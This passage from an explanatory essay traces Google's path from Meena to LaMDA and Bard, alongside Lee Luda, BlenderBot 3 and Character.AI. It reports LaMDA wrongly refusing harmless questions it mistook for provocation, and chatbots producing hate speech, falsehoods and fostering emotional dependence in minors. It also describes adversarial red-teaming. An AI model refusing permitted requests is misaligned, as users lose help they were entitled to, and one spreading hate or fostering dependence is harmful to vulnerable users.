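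People with access to BlenderBot could question it as Gary Marcus had wanted Meena to be questioned. Roller and colleagues asked their own bot about the pun on hay, Harvard and horses that had made Meena briefly famous. In one reply it said it got the joke, but its other replies showed that it didn't. BlenderBot's release doesn't show how an open Meena would have behaved with the general public, because BlenderBot's first users were mostly researchers who had to install it themselves.

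### Lee Luda

The most worrying example of a launch to the general public comes from South Korea. In December 2020 the Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. Clark noted in *Import AI 232* that the company had advertised it as better at conversation than Meena. More than 750,000 people used it, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*. Users soon posted screenshots in which Luda said it "despised" gays and lesbians, "hated" Black people and would "rather die" than live with a disability. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021, after about 20 days.

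Investigators also found that the company had collected users' conversations without permission. It had trained Luda on messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, which it had obtained through one of its earlier products. *Incident 106* in the AI Incident Database gathers reports that about 400 people sued the company and that the country's data protection authority fined it in April 2021 for leaking a massive amount of personal information.

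Luda came back in October 2022. Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the new version composed its own sentences and could no longer repeat ones that people had written. Scatter Lab had also disguised personal details in the training data and added a system to detect and penalise abusive users. In a three-week trial, the company judged 99.56% of a random sample of replies safe, just above its target of 99%. At that rate, if Luda returned to its earlier scale of 750,000 users and each received ten replies, about 33,000 replies would be unsafe.

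Luda's privacy scandal has little bearing on Meena, which Google trained on public posts, not private messages. Luda's hateful replies are more relevant. Its maker, Scatter Lab, thought Luda was better at conversation than Meena, but that didn't make it safe. Luda's failure supports Google's caution about a mass launch. But the Meena team had asked for something limited, and Scatter Lab's later trial suggests that a smaller test is a sensible way to find such problems before a wide release.

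### BlenderBot 3

By August 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, was willing to accept bad publicity. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, internet access and a long-term memory. Meta released the checkpoint and code, and opened a public demo in the United States only.

Within days, BlenderBot 3 was repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election (Meyer, 2022, *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*). It also called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "too creepy and manipulative". Meta had warned users to expect offensive remarks, and it defended the demo instead of closing it. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, said the company had already collected 70,000 conversations that it would use to improve the bot.

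Judging by Meta's BlenderBot 3 demo, which is probably the best guide, a public demo of Meena would have been embarrassing for Google but survivable and useful. The comparison is imperfect. BlenderBot 3 was about 67 times Meena's size and could pick up false claims from the internet, which Meena could not search. Meta also had two more years of safety research to draw on, and Meyer thought the public had grown more tolerant of such failures since Tay, a tolerance Google could not count on in January 2020.

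### Between closed and open

Developers therefore had many options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. They could publish transcripts, share the model with a few partners under contract, invite selected people to a demo, open a demo in one country, or release a small version first. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) later offered a framework for choosing among such options, along with software for testing a chatbot's safety before release. Google did not have that framework in January 2020, but it could draw on OpenAI's template agreement, public since August 2019, and the example of Microsoft's invitation-only demo.

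## From Meena to LaMDA and Bard

Apart from publishing transcripts, Google does not seem to have tried any of these options with Meena. The team kept working on the chatbot inside the company and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In January 2022 Google published a paper on LaMDA with the kind of safety figures that the Meena paper had lacked. By then the chatbot's two best-known developers had left. Google let small groups of outsiders try LaMDA later that year, but did not open a chatbot to the public until it released Bard in March 2023.

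### A larger model that could look things up

The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Thoppilan and colleagues dropped Meena's separate encoder and used only a decoder, which treats the conversation so far as a single text and continues it. They trained it on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times Meena's total. Half of this material was conversation from public forums, and the rest came from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. Training took 58 days on 1,024 chips, compared with 30 days on the same number of chips for Meena.

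A larger model can store more facts, but some facts change after training, and a fluent model tends to make up facts it lacks. The team therefore connected LaMDA to a calculator, a translator and a search system. LaMDA drafts a reply, sends a query to check it, and, after receiving the results, either sends another query or answers the user. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft included the claim that she had inspired the artist Joan Miró. That is unlikely, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. Two searches found no support for the claim. The final reply left it out and mentioned her practice of Japanese flower arrangement, with a link.

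LaMDA learned to do this by imitating crowdworkers, who rewrote its replies after looking up the claims in them. It still made things up. In one conversation it correctly told a user that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon, and a few lines later it credited him with bringing back moon rock.

### Turning the AI Principles into a test

SSA was no longer enough to judge a model this good. LaMDA's scores for sensibleness and specificity averaged 86% on the static test. Humans had scored 82% on that test in 2020, though different raters judged them. The team added a third score, interestingness, for replies that are witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity. A chatbot asked how to throw a ball could answer that you pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but unhelpful.

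A witty, specific reply can still be harmful, so Thoppilan and colleagues measured safety separately. They started from Google's AI Principles, which leaders had reportedly cited when they refused to release Meena, and listed things LaMDA should never do. To avoid harm, it should not encourage self-harm, give medical or financial advice, or explain how to commit violence. To avoid unfair bias, it should not use slurs or stereotypes, or claim that one group is inferior to another. It should also not promote conspiracy theories, spread harmful misinformation, or take sides on political candidates. This list seems to be the closest Google came to publishing a standard that Meena might have failed.

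To collect examples, the team asked crowdworkers, Google employees and volunteers to hold about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke unsafe replies. Google warned them that no safety filters were running and let them stop at any time. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply against the list. A reply counted as safe if at least two of them cleared it on every rule. Of the 48,348 replies they labelled, about one in seven was unsafe.

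The LaMDA team's method shows that a company could let people provoke an unfiltered chatbot under supervision, with consent forms and no public access. However, the participants all worked under Google's rules, so the testing was not independent.

### How LaMDA chose a safer reply

The team used the labels for fine-tuning, a second, shorter round of training on selected examples. LaMDA learned to predict the ratings that crowdworkers would give a reply, so the same model could write replies and grade them. During a conversation it generates several candidates and discards any with a predicted safety score below a set threshold. It then ranks the rest by

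$$\text{score} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each $P$ is the predicted probability that raters would say yes. Suppose a witty but confused reply has probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and a plain one has 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1. The witty reply scores 3.2 and the plain one 3.55, so LaMDA sends the plain one. With equal weights the witty reply would have won.

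Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA's safety on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke it. They also measured groundedness, the share of replies making factual claims that a known source supports. Informativeness is the share of all replies that contain such supported information. The scores before and after fine-tuning, in per cent, were these:

| Measure | 2 billion parameters, before | 2 billion, after | 137 billion, before | 137 billion, after |
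|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 46.5 | 74.8 | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 10.8 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 93.8 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 45.0 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 73.2 |
| Informative | 29.2 | 41.8 | 41.3 | 62.3 |

The largest model's unsafe replies fell from 12% to 4.8%, or from about 175 test turns to about 70. The model came close to human crowdworkers on several measures and beat them on interestingness, though this may be mostly because people put little effort into being interesting for low pay. It remained well below them on safety and groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues noted in Google's summary of the work that they had made the tests for those two measures especially difficult.

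LaMDA's smallest model had 2 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Meena, yet after fine-tuning it was safer than the untuned 137-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuning took three hours on 16 chips. Google could therefore make a chatbot much safer without a giant model, as long as it defined safety and had people label replies. That work was slow and expensive, but it could probably have begun with Meena. The comparison is rough, because LaMDA's training data and design differed from Meena's.

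### What the safety score missed

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged limits in their tests. Most of the people trying to provoke LaMDA found common faults rather than rare, possibly severe ones. The participants were all in the United States, and people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented. The single safety score gave a mildly rude reply the same weight as a dangerous one. It also could not detect a bias that appears only across many conversations, such as rarely describing a woman as a chief executive, or slow effects such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot.

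One example from Thoppilan and colleagues resembles Meena's exchange with a depressed tester, to whom it told jokes. When someone said they were depressed and asked what to do, the model without fine-tuning suggested a walk, a book, a call to a friend and, if those failed, a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned LaMDA recommended watching stand-up comedy, which "makes you laugh and then you will forget about it". Most people would probably prefer the first answer. The rule against medical advice may have kept LaMDA from mentioning a psychiatrist, but one example is not enough to tell. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that some of the fine-tuned model's replies were still problematic.

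### More refusals, and two departures

According to the Journal's story on Fox Business, De Freitas and Shazeer began trying in 2020 to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The attempt got as far as experiments in which the Assistant team used LaMDA to answer users' questions, but executives still would not approve a public demo.

Late in 2020 Google fell out with Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on its AI ethics team, over a paper about the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her for refusing to retract it and then complaining to colleagues. Google denied firing her and claimed the research was not rigorous enough. The paper came out in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and Thoppilan and colleagues cited it among their sources on bias.

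The dispute could well have made executives warier of public demos, but it was about how Google treated its critics, so it mostly threatened the company's reputation. It revealed nothing new about how LaMDA behaved.

The public first saw LaMDA in May 2021, when Pichai presented two prerecorded conversations at Google's annual developer conference. LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. In his speech, as published by Google (2021), Pichai suggested that a student could ask about Pluto and then switch to asking how to make a good paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the examples only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. In its announcement of LaMDA, Google said its highest priority was to minimise risks such as bias, hateful speech and misleading information. The recordings let Google show off the chatbot safely, but nobody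 outside the company could test it.

De Freitas and Shazeer were already preparing to leave. The Journal reported that Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA but would not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated their own company, Character Technologies, that November.

### Blake Lemoine and the 2022 conference

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient and published conversations with it. Most experts rejected the claim. Google said his concerns had no merit and fired him in July for breaking its rules on employment and data security. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned in January that people tend to attribute a personality to chatbots that talk like humans, even when they know they are talking to a machine.

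Lemoine later told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. If so, Google delayed the release because of an argument about sentience, which had little to do with the toxicity and bias it usually cited. But Lemoine is the only named source for this account, and he had reason to think his case important. Google also announced a limited release at that conference, so it may have narrowed its plans instead of abandoning them.

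### AI Test Kitchen

The limited release was an app called AI Test Kitchen. Quartz reported at the time that Google had tried it on thousands of employees and planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers next. In August Google began admitting small groups of Americans who had signed up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

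Users could chat with LaMDA only in demos that limited the conversation. In one, LaMDA described an imaginary visit to a place the user named. In another, it broke a goal into smaller tasks, and in a third, it talked only about dogs. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

When the app reached New Zealand in October, Google (2022) reported that its own expert testers, after a year of internal work, had found that LaMDA could still stereotype people by gender or culture. It also sometimes failed to answer harmless questions because it mistook them for attempts to provoke it. Google had added filters and ways of keeping conversations on topic, which it said had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. These findings support the view that Google's safety concerns were real, but they also show that the company was willing to proceed despite known faults if it controlled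 the setting.

Google now called outside feedback "the next, most helpful step" for improving LaMDA. LaMDA had better safeguards by 2022 than Meena had in 2020, but Google could also have tried Meena cautiously through a demo restricted to a few topics.

### Bard

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT's release and the day before Microsoft showed its new version of Bing. Pichai wrote in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard would go first to "trusted testers". The chatbot ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people.

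Google told the Journal that it often reassessed its conditions for launching products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if imperfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. It also said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years.

On 21 March Google began letting people in the United States and Britain sign up to try Bard. Google admitted in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that Bard could repeat stereotypes and state falsehoods with confidence, and gave an example of it getting the scientific name of a house plant wrong. Google limited the length of conversations, as Microsoft had done after Bing's chatbot disturbed some of its users. It again said that the next step was to get feedback from more people.

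Bard was a product of the work done since Meena, and was probably safer than a chatbot released without that work would have been. But Google's two posts do not include the size of Bard's model or a safety score for it. In the last published figures, LaMDA scored below human level, and its smaller versions were less well grounded than the largest one. Google may have made further progress in private during 2022, but "excitement", while a reason to move faster, is not evidence that a chatbot has become safe.

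### Character.AI

The departed developers moved faster than Google, and their startup, Character Technologies, opened its chatbot service, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT's release. Users could create characters to talk to or choose ones made by other people, including historical figures such as Socrates and stock types such as psychologists. In 2024 Google brought Shazeer back as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's technology, and made him a leader of its Gemini models. In June 2026 he announced that he was moving to OpenAI.

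By then Character.AI was notorious for its effect on children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to one of its characters. His mother sued that October, arguing that the service lacked proper safeguards and used addictive design to keep people talking. Other families filed similar lawsuits. Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024 and barred them from its open-ended chats from November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle the mother's lawsuit and related cases on undisclosed terms.

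Google's earlier refusals could hurt it in a case like this, because they suggest that its leaders had seen risks in the founders' previous chatbot. They could equally help Google by suggesting that it had declined to take those risks itself. Because of the settlement, no jury had to decide between these readings.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale of its data. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

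In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the chatbot platform. Its bid was worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million and noted that a court hearing was still to come.

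These deaths are weak evidence that Google was right not to release Meena. Character.AI let millions of people, many of them minors, build lasting relationships with characters designed to play a friend, therapist or lover. Meena made small talk and could take in at most seven earlier turns of a conversation, so anything a user said about their troubles would have dropped out of its input within minutes. Google could also have excluded children from a limited release.

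The deaths do show the importance of emotional dependence, one of the dangers that LaMDA's safety score could not measure.
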